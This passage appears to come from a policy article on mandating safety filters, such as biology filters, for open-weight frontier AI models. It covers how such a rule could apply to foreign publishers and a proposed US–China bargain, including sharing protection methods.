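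Lawmakers could reduce the foreign advantage by applying the rule to every model that a company hosts or sells in the country, as the EU does in principle. An American host would then have to meet the same standard for Kimi as for Ergo. Foreign publishers that want to reach that market might find it easier to filter every copy than to maintain two versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's safety chapter may shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers. That is more plausible for a cheap filter than for a safeguard that makes a model worse for the publisher's customers at home.

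The United States could also make its mandate depend on China adopting a similar one. Hedlin thinks such a bargain would be easier if both countries published frontier open models, since each would then accept comparable limits. Otherwise, an American proposal to restrict open weights would look like an attempt to cripple a Chinese industry. Hedlin also wants the United States to share its protection methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. A biology filter is a good candidate for sharing because it costs a publisher little and each country benefits when the other uses it.
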